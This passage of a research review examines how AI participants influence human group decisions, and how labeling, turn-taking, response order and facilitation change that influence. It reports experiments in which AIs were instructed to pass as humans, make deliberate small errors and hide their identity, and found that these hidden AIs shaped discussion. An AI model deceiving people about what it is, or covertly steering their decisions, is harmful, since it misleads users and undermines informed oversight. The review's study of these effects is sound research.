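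If that is right, a group has to hide the labels, because moving the discussion into a chat does not make anyone anonymous. People could take the label "AI" as a sign of high or low competence. The role of first advocate is harder to equalize. People shared it by email because nobody had to wait to speak, but an AI that answers within seconds could be first in almost every discussion, whatever name it appears under.

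### Nicknames and undetected AIs

The survival teams that Choi and colleagues studied offer some indirect evidence. The researchers gave every participant, including the AI, a randomly generated nickname to prevent bias about gender or ethnicity. The AI still wrote most of the words. In many teams, students soon recognized it by its style, and even its slang and emojis struck them as inauthentic. Because all the teams used nicknames, the experiment can't show how much the AI would have talked, or how much the students would have deferred to it, if it had been labeled as something like "AI assistant".

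Yan and colleagues hid their AIs much better. In their experiment with 905 people in groups of three, everyone appeared as Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and nobody knew that an AI might be present. The AIs had instructions to write casually, make occasional small errors, hedge, correct themselves and never reveal what they were. When asked afterwards whether each teammate was a person or an AI, participants correctly identified 31 percent of the AIs but also mistook 28 percent of the people for AIs, so they could hardly tell the difference.

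An AI can evidently change how a group works even when the other members don't know it is an AI. Compared with all-human groups, one hidden contrarian AI lowered the quality of discussion by 0.86 standard deviations and people's sense of safety by 0.67, while a hidden supportive one raised the quality of discussion by 0.59.

On the survival ranking, people with one contrarian AI teammate improved their individual answers more than people in all-human groups did, by about 0.85 standard deviations. This result comes closest to measuring whether a hidden AI's influence helps or harms accuracy, but the pattern is irregular. Two supportive AIs also helped, whereas a single supportive AI had no clear effect. The researchers measured improvement rather than how far people moved towards the AI's own ranking, so the result does not give an influence weight.

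Yan and colleagues conclude that the AIs' influence did not depend on whether people recognized them, because the main effects remained after controlling for each person's skill at detecting AIs. This control is weak because each person judged only two teammates, so the detection score could take only three values and much of its variation must be luck. A more serious problem is that no group had an AI that everyone knew about, so the experiment shows that hidden AIs have influence, but not whether they have more or less than visible ones.

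Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, examined how people had made these judgments, apparently using much of the same data. Participants suspected teammates who replied quickly or seemed scripted, but these signs had little to do with who was an AI. Knowing more about AI did not help them. Software could tell the AIs from the humans very accurately using their messages and timing, so the AIs did have a recognizable style, but people were looking for the wrong features. Members of a permanent team, who read the same AI every day, might eventually learn the right ones.

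AI agents also shaped a group's language despite anonymity in the game described in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*. Over 40 rounds, people and agents met in random anonymous pairs, described the same abstract shape, and saw each other's descriptions. When agents made up a third of the participants, they contributed 61 percent of the words that the group settled on. Their share of the underlying ideas, such as seeing the shape as a rabbit or as a set of triangles, was much closer to a third. The published ratio of idea share to word share (0.60) implies that it was about 36 percent.

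This game resembles the pool without names, because players couldn't link a description to the same partner's earlier ones. The agents ran on the same model and described the shape similarly from the start, so a player who met three of them would see what looked like three people agreeing. People at first resisted descriptions from partners they took for AIs, then accepted them as such descriptions became common. When the researchers told the agents to keep their own descriptions, the ratio of ideas to words rose from 0.60 to 1.30, but the group agreed less. No description of the shape was correct, so this influence can't be judged by accuracy.

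### Does it matter if people know that an AI wrote it?

Hiding the source can only reduce an AI's influence if knowing the source increases it. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this most directly in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. They had GPT-4o write a message in favour of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, and showed 1,601 Americans one message each. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message.

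The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Almost 95 percent of those who saw the AI label believed it, but it did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. Messages with the AI label were 1.0 point less persuasive than those with the human label (plausible range from 2.9 less to 0.8 more) and 0.1 points more persuasive than those with no label (from 1.7 less to 2.0 more). On these figures, removing an AI's label would change the roughly 10-point effect by at most about two points in either direction.

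The label may matter more to some people. Among participants who believed what they were told about the author, the gap between the AI and human labels was a borderline significant 1.8 points, and older participants responded less to messages with the AI label. The word "expert" may also have offset some distrust of AI. Few people hold firm views on the policies tested, and each participant, working alone, read a single message.

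A small piece of evidence from conversations points the same way. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues on counterintuitive questions, some participants talked to a human persuader instead of an AI. Of these, 53 percent thought the human was an AI, and this made no difference to how often they were persuaded. These beliefs were not randomly assigned, so people who suspected an AI may have differed from the rest. Among participants who talked to an AI, 94 percent recognized it. Eight of the nine who took it for a human were persuaded, compared with 69 percent of the others, but nine people are too few to show a difference.

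Some evidence suggests that labeling reduces an AI's influence. According to *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Karinshak and colleagues found that people considered vaccination messages by language models more persuasive than messages by humans, unless a label clearly showed that an AI had written them. However, that experiment measured how persuasive people thought the messages were, and Gallegos and colleagues point out that such ratings do not necessarily match how much people change their minds.

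### A junior colleague's view in an AI's words

In one group experiment, hiding a person's view behind an AI seems to have made the group take it less seriously. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided 96 participants into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups decided which of three candidates to promote or which contractor to hire. The instructions led seniors to prefer a safe option and juniors a bold one, and the juniors believed the seniors would decide their bonus. Everyone wrote under a pseudonym, but the chat showed each person's rank.

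Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the AI regularly posted counterarguments. In the other half it did the same, but the junior could also send it private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. Only the junior knew about this channel. The AI's own counterarguments were meant to disguise the junior's messages, because an anonymous suggestion box would have revealed that somebody in the group disagreed.

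An earlier draft of the study, *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, gives the juniors' ratings on scales from 1 to 7.

| Juniors' average rating | No AI | AI with its own counterarguments | AI that also rephrased the junior's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

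Juniors with the private channel wrote somewhat longer messages in the open chat, but no more of them. They felt less safe because they watched the group ignore their views. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," one senior said. Another said the AI's words carried less weight because it was not a person. Juniors were happier when the AI made only its own arguments, since they felt less alone in disagreeing and had no personal stake in its messages.

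Only about a dozen juniors used the private channel, but the drop in safety was large enough that chance probably doesn't explain it. It is less certain that the seniors ignored the messages because they carried the AI's name. The seniors had a majority, a reason to prefer the other option, and power over the junior's bonus, so they might have ignored the same point from a person and given a different excuse. To find out, the researchers would have had to post some of the juniors' messages under a human pseudonym.

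If the seniors' account is accurate, hiding an AI's identity would increase its influence in such a group. This fits the reluctance to follow an AI that Berger and colleagues found. It need not conflict with the experiment on labels, because the effect of a label could vary greatly between meetings. Someone who reads a well-argued message on an unfamiliar policy has little reason to think about who wrote it, while someone with a firm opinion may look for a reason to dismiss an objection and find one in the fact that it came from an AI.

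### The comparison nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned mixed groups of people and AI to named or anonymous discussion and then compared the AI's influence with its accuracy. Such an experiment could label the AI as an AI in one set of groups, leave it unlabeled in a second, and have a third read a pool of messages without names. On questions with known answers, researchers could compare how much influence the AI had in each set with how much its accuracy warranted.

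Small differences between the designs would be hard to detect. Gallegos and colleagues calculated that they needed about 500 people per label to have a good chance of finding a three-point effect. A hundred people in groups also provide less information than a hundred who answer separately, because group members influence each other. But an effect too small for a moderately large experiment to detect would do little to solve a problem of dominance.

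Until someone tests this directly, the best estimate comes from combining the experiments on labels with those on hidden AIs. They suggest that hiding an AI's identity does little to reduce its influence on average, and might increase it among people who distrust AI. The effect of pooling is even less certain, because pooling changes both how people count opinions and what they believe about the source, and these changes could work in opposite directions.

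### What anonymity costs

A group that can't tell which messages come from the AI can't learn how good the AI is. The trivia teams could mute a bad AI teammate, and Liu's quiz takers could learn to distrust Claude, only because they knew whose mistakes they were seeing. Pseudonyms that last for one meeting let members learn how good each participant is during that meeting, but members can't apply what they learned to the next one. Pooling messages without names prevents this learning entirely.

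The loss is largest when the AI's accuracy is very different from everyone else's. Suppose the AI in the records meeting typically misses by four weeks (an error variance of 16) and its colleagues by two. If the group must weight all four estimates equally because it can't tell them apart, its expected squared error is 1.75. The error would fall to 1.33 without the AI, and to 1.23 if the group knew which estimate was the AI's and gave it a weight of 0.08. An organizer can avoid part of this loss by recording who wrote what and revealing it after the decision, so that the group can still track the AI's accuracy.

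Hidden AIs also make people suspicious of each other. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports that 61 percent of participants in online discussions without any AI believed that someone in their discussion was an AI. A colleague who writes quickly and fluently may lose influence because others mistake them for the AI. In a small team, anonymity may also fail to protect people with unusual opinions, who need it most. Lee and colleagues note that anonymous feedback often fails in small groups because such opinions reveal who holds them.

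Keeping an AI unrecognized can require deliberate deception. Yan and colleagues had to instruct their AI to make small errors, and they told participants the truth afterwards. A company that did the same in its meetings would have trouble with European law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that they know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty. A separate duty to label AI-written text covers text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, so it would rarely apply to a team's internal chat.

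Giving everyone a pseudonym and clearly marking the AI avoids this problem. A pool without names is harder to judge. An organizer could announce at the start that one of the four participants is an AI without saying which messages it writes. This tells people they are interacting with an AI, as the Act's wording requires, but whether it does so clearly enough is debatable. The results on labels make secrecy harder to justify. If people respond to an AI's arguments much the same way whether or not they know the source, a team that hides the AI loses a record of the AI's mistakes and gains very little.

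## Do rules about turns, length and order reduce an AI's influence?

Hiding who wrote a message doesn't limit how much or how early the AI writes. A team can also make rules about the discussion itself. Four kinds of rule are common, and each blocks a different way for the AI to gain influence.

| Rule | What it blocks | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Equal turns | Replying to every message | Long turns, early answers, persuasive arguments |
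| Limits on length or speed | Filling the conversation, answering before anyone has had time to think | Frequent turns, short but persuasive arguments |
| AI speaks last or only when asked | Setting the answer against which the group judges all others | Having the last word, echoing what the group already thinks |
| Private judgments first | Supplying people's opinion before they have formed one | Winning people over afterwards |

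### Equal turns

A rule of equal turns stops an AI from answering everybody, but it doesn't make the turns equally long. In Choi and colleagues' survival teams, each made up of two students and an AI, the AI wrote around 70 percent of the words. If the three had strictly taken turns, it would still have written 66 percent.

If every message has the same influence regardless of length, as in the linear discrepancy model, equal turns would have lowered the AI's influence weight from about 0.4 to a third. If people respond to the number of words or reasons instead, equal turns would have changed that weight very little.

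Much of the enthusiasm for equal turns comes from *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), in which Anita Woolley and colleagues gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for 43 percent of the variation. Only some of the groups wore badges that recorded turns. Among these, groups in which a few people took most of the turns scored lower on the factor (a correlation of −0.41). In an analysis that included turn-taking, the share of women and members' skill at reading emotions, only the skill at reading emotions was statistically significant.

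Other psychologists have disputed most of this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found no benefit from equal turns, while members' own IQ accounted for about 80 percent of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) argued that the data hardly support a single factor. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues replied in 2021 with data from 1,356 groups. They again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted its score better than its members' individual skill did.

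Even if Woolley was right, the original study only observed turn-taking, so it doesn't show that imposing it would help. People may share turns evenly because they all have something to contribute, which a rule can't create. The study also counted turns, not words, and that difference matters much more when one member writes four times as much per turn as the others.

### Limits on length and speed

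A limit on message length also fails, because the AI can take more turns, as it did in the rescue experiment.

A running word limit would close both gaps. To hold an AI to a share s of the text, software would cap its total at s/(1 − s) times the number of words everyone else has written so far. If three colleagues have written 300 words and the AI is allowed a quarter of the text, its total can be at most 100 words. Replying to every message would then not let it exceed its share.

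But an AI held to human speed and length can still be very persuasive, as it was in the debater study. A word limit may also deprive the group of information. In a hidden profile task, for example, the AI may use its hundred words on an argument and leave out a fact that only it has.

A delay is meant instead to give people time to form their own view. It does not limit what the AI can write once the time is up.

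### Older procedures for committees

Long before language models, researchers combined such rules into complete procedures to keep talkative or senior people from deciding everything.

André Delbecq and Andrew Van de Ven developed the nominal group technique around 1970. Members first write down ideas in silence, then take turns reading out one idea at a time. Somebody lists the ideas for everyone to see, and nobody comments during this step. Next, the group discusses the ideas one by one, mainly to clarify them. Finally, each member privately ranks or scores the ideas, and the group adds up the results.

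In 1974, Van de Ven and Delbecq had 60 groups of seven define the job of a student dormitory counsellor. Groups that used the nominal group technique, in which members take turns sharing ideas, or the Delphi method produced over 50% more ideas than groups that just talked. We can infer little from this about whether they would also have made better choices. With an AI member, the rotation would need a limit on the number of ideas, because the AI could continue long after everyone else had run out.

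The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, eliminates conversation. A coordinator sends the same questions to several experts, who answer separately and anonymously. The coordinator reports back the median and the spread of the answers, often with the reasons behind the extreme ones, and the experts revise their answers. After a few rounds, when the answers have settled, the coordinator takes the median as the group's answer.

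In Gene Rowe and George Wright's 1999 review of Delphi trials, Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Compared with a plain average of separate estimates, they were more accurate in twelve studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Yet in a 1973 experiment by David Gustafson and colleagues, people estimated probabilities best when they wrote down an estimate, talked and then estimated again, and worst when they got feedback without talking.

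Becker and colleagues attribute such contradictions to the experimenters' choice of questions, since discussion helps when most first estimates are on the same side of the average as the truth. They also argue that exchanging only numbers limits how much influence anyone can gain, because the main way to gain it is to keep the same estimate while others revise theirs. An AI could still gain influence this way, since it can keep the same estimate indefinitely.

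Taking the median of a team's estimates gives some protection against an AI's influence. If four people estimate 8, 9, 9 and 10 weeks and an AI estimates 13, the median is 9 and the mean is 9.8. If the AI says 30 instead, the median is still 9, but the mean rises to 13.2. However, the median doesn't help if people have already moved their own estimates towards the AI's.

The stepladder technique controls when each member joins a group's discussion. In a group of four, two members first discuss the problem. A third, who has been thinking about it alone, then joins them and presents a solution before hearing theirs. After the three discuss it, the fourth joins in the same way, and the group decides only once everyone is present. Steven Rogelberg and colleagues (1992) tested this with a survival ranking task. Stepladder groups beat their best member's own ranking 56 percent of the time, compared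 with 13 percent for ordinary groups. But Jennifer Winquist and Timothy Franz reported a series of failed replications in 2008, so the benefit is doubtful.

The rule that newcomers speak before they listen could still be useful for an AI. An AI that joins last can't give the first answer, and if it has to give its estimate before it reads the others' answers, it can't copy theirs.

### Who answers first?

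Most experiments on when people should see an AI's input have studied one person deciding alone. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) showed 278 people four Amazon products, each with a set of customer reviews and an AI summary of reviews that the researchers had edited to be positive or negative. Reading a summary moved people's ratings towards it by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale if it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points if it came after. The reviews had much the same effect in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes influenced them more. A team that opens its meeting with an AI summary may therefore give the AI more influence than its members realize.

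The effect of order was smaller among experts. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists checked X-rays for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw from the start which findings the AI had flagged and confirmed 71 percent of them. The other eight recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the flags and confirmed 65 percent. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Recording a diagnosis first took no extra time, as both groups averaged just over three minutes per image.

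The radiologists who wrote down their judgments first changed only 5 percent of the diagnoses that conflicted with the AI's flags, which was probably too few. The AI was right on 94 percent of findings and these radiologists on 90 percent. They disagreed with it on about 12 percent of findings, so the AI must have been right in roughly two thirds of those disagreements. Writing down a judgment first can therefore give an accurate AI too little influence.

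*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways of holding back an AI's answer. The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, which a simulated AI identified correctly 75 percent of the time. Some people saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others had to commit to their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines these three designs because their results did not differ significantly.

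| Chose the right ingredient | No AI | AI's suggestion at once | AI's suggestion held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Holding back the AI's suggestion reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong, people picked the wrong ingredient it suggested 48 percent of the time instead of 64 percent, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that holding back the suggestion lowered accuracy by about five percentage points on the questions the AI got right.

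A trial with 70 physicians had similar results. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians who consulted a customized GPT-4 from the beginning with others who first worked out a diagnosis using ordinary references. Those who started with the AI scored 85 percent and those who consulted it second scored 82 percent, compared with 75 percent without AI. The difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, those who started with the AI scored significantly higher, by about nine points. The AI alone scored higher than the average physician, so physicians who relied on it more had a good chance of improving their scores.

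The same trial revealed a problem with letting the AI go second. The instructions told the AI to analyse each case independently before considering the physician's answers, but it saw those answers in the same message. In 14 of 29 such cases, its own list of possible diagnoses contained all three of the physician's. When it had not seen the physician's answers, this happened in 1 of 29. A physician who takes the AI's agreement as confirmation may only be seeing their own opinion repeated. GPT-4 is an old model and newer ones may follow the instruction better, but a team can avoid the problem by getting the AI's answer before it sees anyone else's.

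Committing first also doesn't guarantee that people stay independent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made an estimate, saw an AI's recommendation and estimated again. In their final answers, they gave their own first estimate only slightly more weight than the AI's, and they moved further towards the AI under time pressure. As in the earlier example with three colleagues, an AI can have more than half of the influence when everyone moves halfway towards it, even if they all wrote down a judgment first. The written judgments are most useful if the group keeps them and compares them with the final answer.

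### An AI that waits for an invitation

*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (Johnson, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the choice between an AI that is always present and one that people call in, using live conversation. Eighteen pairs of friends, colleagues or partners discussed three problems for a fictional school over video, spending about 12 to 15 minutes on each. A GPT-4o voice agent named Lisa took part. The researchers had secretly assigned it a preferred answer to each problem.

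Each pair used a different arrangement for each problem. In one, the agent sat at the virtual table and could speak during a silence. In another, it waited at the edge of the screen with a raised hand until somebody invited it in. In the third, participants could consult it only in private rooms.

Participants' ratings of how much the agent had influenced the final decision did not differ significantly between the arrangements. With only 18 pairs, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. People are also poor judges of an AI's influence, so the pairs' behavior is more informative than their ratings.

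Many participants invited the agent in earlier than they had intended because they saw its raised hand and were curious. Most then let it stay for the rest of the discussion, even when it visibly frustrated them. Dismissing it took only a click, but could mean negotiating with a partner who wanted it to stay. The right to dismiss the agent therefore did little to limit its part in the conversation. However, because the agent had to wait for an invitation, pairs had time to come up with their own ideas first. When it joined, it mostly reworked those ideas, whereas an agent present from the start supplied more new ones.

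In the private rooms, people fully controlled what they brought back, and many used that control to win the argument. One asked the agent for the best argument to "destroy" the partner's reasoning. Others reported only the parts that supported their own side. The agent's influence was also harder to notice there. One pair had agreed to build a school course around cultural experiences, and a participant suggested a Japanese tea ceremony to the agent. The agent connected the ceremony with trade routes, and trade then shaped the rest of the pair's discussion.

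The arrangements changed both the agent's presence and people's control over it, so the experiment can't separate their effects. It also didn't test speaking limits, because every arrangement limited the agent to two unprompted turns in a row. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a system could withdraw the agent automatically when people stop engaging with it. It would be simpler for each invitation to cover a single answer, so that nobody has to ask the agent to leave.

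### How products decide when to speak

Current products differ in whether someone must mention the AI before it answers. OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams* tells channel members to mention the assistant when they want an answer and again if they want a change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Business release notes* describe separate workspace agents that respond to relevant follow-up messages in a Slack thread after someone has mentioned them once. Their creators can also set them to answer automatically in public channels.

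OpenAI's now-retired ChatGPT group chats let the model decide more about when and how to take part, although members could call on it by name and write instructions for how it should respond in each group. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) suggested using it as "an impartial referee" to settle a friendly debate. A group that does this lets the AI both speak last and decide the outcome.

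Claude Tag also speaks without an invitation. A small program used to look at each new message separately and decide whether Claude should act. Since August, according to Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026), Claude has used the context of the whole channel to decide whether to reply briefly, start longer work in a thread, add the message to work already under way, or say nothing. A brief reply has to be verifiable and tell people in the channel something they don't already know. Anthropic grades these choices on principles such as how useful the comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person would be better suited to respond. If Claude repeatedly finds nothing to add in a channel, it stops following the channel until somebody mentions Claude.

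The requirement to add something new should discourage the repetition that Choi and colleagues saw in their survival teams. But these criteria can't stop a confidently wrong AI from responding, because it will classify its mistaken answer as useful. They also don't cover whether people in the channel have had time to form their own view. A team that wants to give people that time has to arrange it, and any member can switch off automatic responses so that Claude responds in the channel only when someone tags it.

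Invitations to Claude also tend to last, as they did in Johnson's experiment. Anthropic's *Control when Claude Tag responds* explains that once Claude has joined a thread, it receives every later reply without another mention. Telling Claude to stay quiet in the channel doesn't cover threads it has already joined, so members have to quiet those one by one.

### A protocol for four people and an AI

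A team can combine the rules so that each covers a gap left by another. Suppose four colleagues and an AI have to estimate how many weeks it will take to move company records. The times below are rough guesses for a question of moderate difficulty.

| Step | Minutes | Information the group may lose |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The organizer gets the AI's estimate and reasons in a separate chat and keeps them hidden | 1 | The AI doesn't know facts that only the colleagues have |
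| 2. Each colleague privately writes an estimate, a confidence rating and the facts behind it | 5 | People may cling to a poor first guess |
| 3. Colleagues read out their facts in turn, without their estimates | 8 | Nobody can follow up on a point immediately |
| 4. The organizer posts the AI's estimate and reasons, in at most 100 words | 2 | Facts that don't fit, or that would have helped earlier |
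| 5. Open discussion, in which each question to the AI gets one short answer | 10 | Errors that the AI would have corrected unasked |
| 6. Each colleague privately writes a final estimate, and the organizer averages the four | 2 | Remaining disagreements that more talk might have resolved |

The whole process takes 28 minutes. For four people, that takes over an hour more combined working time than a ten-minute chat, so it makes sense only for important decisions. Microsoft's Facilitator for Teams can already show everyone a countdown timer, which would help with the timed steps.

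The confidence ratings in the second step help the organizer interpret what happens later. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 cases in which 27 people's first answers differed from an AI's. With each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale, the odds of adopting the AI's answer fell by about 42 percent. A team that keeps these ratings can find out whether confident people are often wrong on a certain kind of question.

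The AI has no vote in the last step because the colleagues have already taken its estimate into account. If each colleague has an error variance of 4 and the AI has one of 2, as before, the AI's warranted weight among four colleagues is a third. Colleagues who each move a third of the way towards the AI give it that weight when the organizer averages their estimates. If the organizer also counted the AI's estimate as a fifth vote, its weight would rise to 0.47. If the colleagues had moved halfway, the AI's weight would be 0.5 without a vote, with an expected squared error of 0.75, and 0.6 with a vote, with an expected squared error of 0.88. The lowest possible expected squared error is 0.67, and the team's error without the AI would be 1.00.

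Keeping the first estimates lets the organizer check how far the group moved toward the AI's estimate. Suppose four colleagues start at 8, 9, 9 and 10 weeks, the AI says 13, and the colleagues' final estimates are 9, 10, 10 and 11. Their average has moved from 9 to 10, a quarter of the distance to the AI's estimate. A colleague's argument may have caused some of that movement, and one meeting proves little. But over many meetings, the team can use these figures to see whether it keeps moving most of the way to the AI's estimate when the AI's past accuracy doesn't justify it.

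For a yes-or-no choice, the organizer can count the private votes from the second step. If the votes are independent, and each of the four colleagues is right 70 percent of the time and the AI 80 percent, the best rule is to follow the majority of the colleagues and let the AI break a two-two tie. The group is then right 86 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent if it tossed a coin to break ties. This works only while the votes are independent, so the group should replace the private votes with later ones only if the discussion has brought out a fact that some members didn't know.

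The protocol can't stop people from asking their own AI assistants about the question beforehand. If they did, their private estimates would already reflect an AI's opinion, and the organizer would underestimate AI's influence. Asking everyone to note whether they consulted an AI takes a few seconds, though it relies on their honesty.

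## Does it help to make the AI a facilitator instead of a member?

The rules in that protocol restrain an AI that argues for its own estimate. A team could instead have the AI run the meeting without giving its opinion. Researchers who study meetings distinguish process interventions, such as keeping time or prompting quiet members, from content interventions, in which the facilitator adds facts or recommendations. An AI limited to process interventions might help people combine what they know without steering them towards its own answer.

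When the AI is accurate, making it a facilitator deprives the group of a useful estimate. In the records meeting, the three colleagues had an expected squared error of 1.33 without the AI and 0.80 if they gave its estimate the warranted weight. A facilitator that adds nothing of substance could match 0.80 only by improving the colleagues' own estimates, so that each colleague's typical miss fell from 2 weeks to about 1.55. Even to match a group dominated by the AI, with a weight of 0.7, it would have to reduce the typical miss to about 1.8 weeks. Facilitation looks more promising when people hold facts that the AI lacks, as in a hidden profile task.

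### A facilitator for a hiring committee

Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned 138 three-person groups doing the faculty-hiring task to have no AI, a private facilitator for each member, or one facilitator that wrote to the whole group. The facilitators had access to the chat but not to the candidates' ratings, so they could not identify the right choice at the start.

The system decided when to speak by scoring three possible messages: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and a devil's advocate message that challenged an emerging agreement. It checked the chat every ten seconds, and if somebody had posted, GPT-5 rated how helpful each message would be from 0 to 100. The summary scored higher when people were discussing several attributes in parallel, the nudge when someone had been silent for eight to ten lines, and the devil's advocate message when everyone agreed quickly without considering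 alternatives. A message scored lower if the system had recently sent one of the same kind.

The facilitator spoke only if the highest score was above 70. For example, if a summary scored 55, a nudge 82 and an objection 40, GPT-5 would write a nudge of up to 75 words. If anyone posted while it was writing, the system discarded its draft and started again. The researchers picked the threshold with the help of pilot conversations and did not compare it with others, so a different one might work better.

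Groups agreed on the right candidate 32.6 percent of the time without AI and 56.5 percent with either kind of facilitator. The gain was 24 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 7 to 41. The experiment counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the right candidate, so a facilitator could raise the score by improving people's judgment or by getting them to agree. The published odds ratios let readers calculate how many groups were unanimous.

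| Out of 46 groups | No AI | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous and right | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous and wrong | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Divided | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Most of the gain came with more frequent unanimity. If the facilitated groups had agreed just as often but been right in only 65 percent of their unanimous decisions, their overall accuracy would still have been 52 to 54 percent. A committee that decides by majority might therefore gain less, because two members of a divided group may already have favoured the right candidate.

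The additional unanimous groups mostly chose the right candidate, so the facilitators did not just push people to agree on anything. There were 11 more groups that agreed on the right candidate and only 3 or 4 more that agreed on a wrong one, whereas about a third would have been right if they had chosen at random. Groups with a shared facilitator also mentioned more of the private facts about the right candidate (2.3 on average, compared with 1.7 without AI). Groups with private facilitators did not mention significantly more, but they repeated public facts about half as often, allowing for how much they discussed.

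Some groups seem to have agreed more because of trust than because of shared evidence. In 15 of the 26 groups that got the answer right with private facilitators, at most one member had seen enough specific ratings to identify the best candidate. The others may have accepted a general claim, for example that one candidate had the most exceptional ratings.

The facilitator's nudges did not make people's contributions more equal in length. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone writes the same number of words, averaged about 0.19 with and without AI. In a group of three, that corresponds to members writing shares such as 19, 33 and 48 percent of the words. However, a quiet member can still supply a decisive fact in very few words.

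The facilitator could also take up much of the discussion. The three people wrote about 210 words between them on average, so three facilitator messages at the 75-word limit would have exceeded their total.

### More facts, but no better decisions

A larger experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 1,475 people in 281 groups to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. In each group, five members each received about half of a set of 30 facts. The full set favoured Eldoron, but every member's own facts favoured Myloria.

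Some groups had no facilitator, and some saw a single message at the start that encouraged them to share what they knew. Others had either a sixth participant or GPT-4o as facilitator. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone contributed and to "act as a scoreboard" for pros and cons. Neither received any facts about the cities. GPT-4o wrote to the group every 90 seconds during the ten-minute discussion and whenever someone addressed it.

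| Share of groups | No facilitator | One-time message | Human facilitator | GPT-4o facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every member added a new fact | 39% | 44% | 47% | 61% |
| Facts mentioned favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |
| Chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |

Groups with GPT-4o as facilitator mentioned on average 2.9 more facts than groups without a facilitator and 2.5 more than groups with a human one. The gain seems to have come at least partly from people who would otherwise have added nothing. GPT-4o addressed a member directly in 68 percent of its messages, compared with 25 percent for human facilitators. Some participants appreciated the direct messages, while others felt singled out.

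The decisions did not improve. The differences in the last row of the table could easily be due to chance, and GPT-4o is unlikely to have raised the share of right decisions by more than about 7 percentage points. The second row shows that missing information was only part of the problem. Counting each positive fact as plus one and each negative fact as minus one, the facts people had mentioned favoured Eldoron in 63 percent of groups with GPT-4o, yet only 23 percent chose it. Facts about Myloria were also more strongly associated with the decision than facts about Eldoron, perhaps because everyone had started out preferring Myloria.

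The human facilitators were ordinary participants without training, so the experiment provides little evidence about professionals. They also wrote much less, about nine messages of nine words each. GPT-4o sent seven messages averaging 79 words, or roughly 550 words in ten minutes, and participants found it more distracting.

Several differences could explain why facilitation improved decisions about candidates but not about cities. The hiring groups knew how to score the candidates, whereas people comparing cities had to judge how much each fact mattered. One member of each hiring group also started with information that favoured the right candidate and could argue for that choice, while nobody in the city groups started with information that favoured the right city. GPT-5 is also newer than GPT-4o and had instructions to challenge early agreement.

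Agreement also had less room to rise in the city experiment than in the hiring experiment. About 90 percent of the city groups were unanimous, and the researchers required only a majority for a decision. A facilitator that mainly helped people agree could therefore have raised the score in the hiring task and had almost no effect on the choice of city.

A smaller experiment suggests that a facilitator can even hinder a group. For a master's thesis, *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, Hsu (2026) had groups of three people solve a hidden profile task in a chat with an AI agent. The agent asked for information, integrated what people had said, did both, or did not intervene. Groups whose agent did not intervene made the most accurate decisions and felt the most autonomous.

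The agent that only asked questions got people to share more of their private facts, but it also gave them more to keep track of, and their decisions got worse. The agent that only integrated information seemed helpful to participants but didn't get them to share enough. Combining the two functions offset some of these drawbacks. Hsu lists initial preferences for the right answer as a limitation of the study, and these could have given some groups a head start. Still, the result for questions alone resembles the one for the cities, where more facts did not lead to better choices.

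### An AI that always objects

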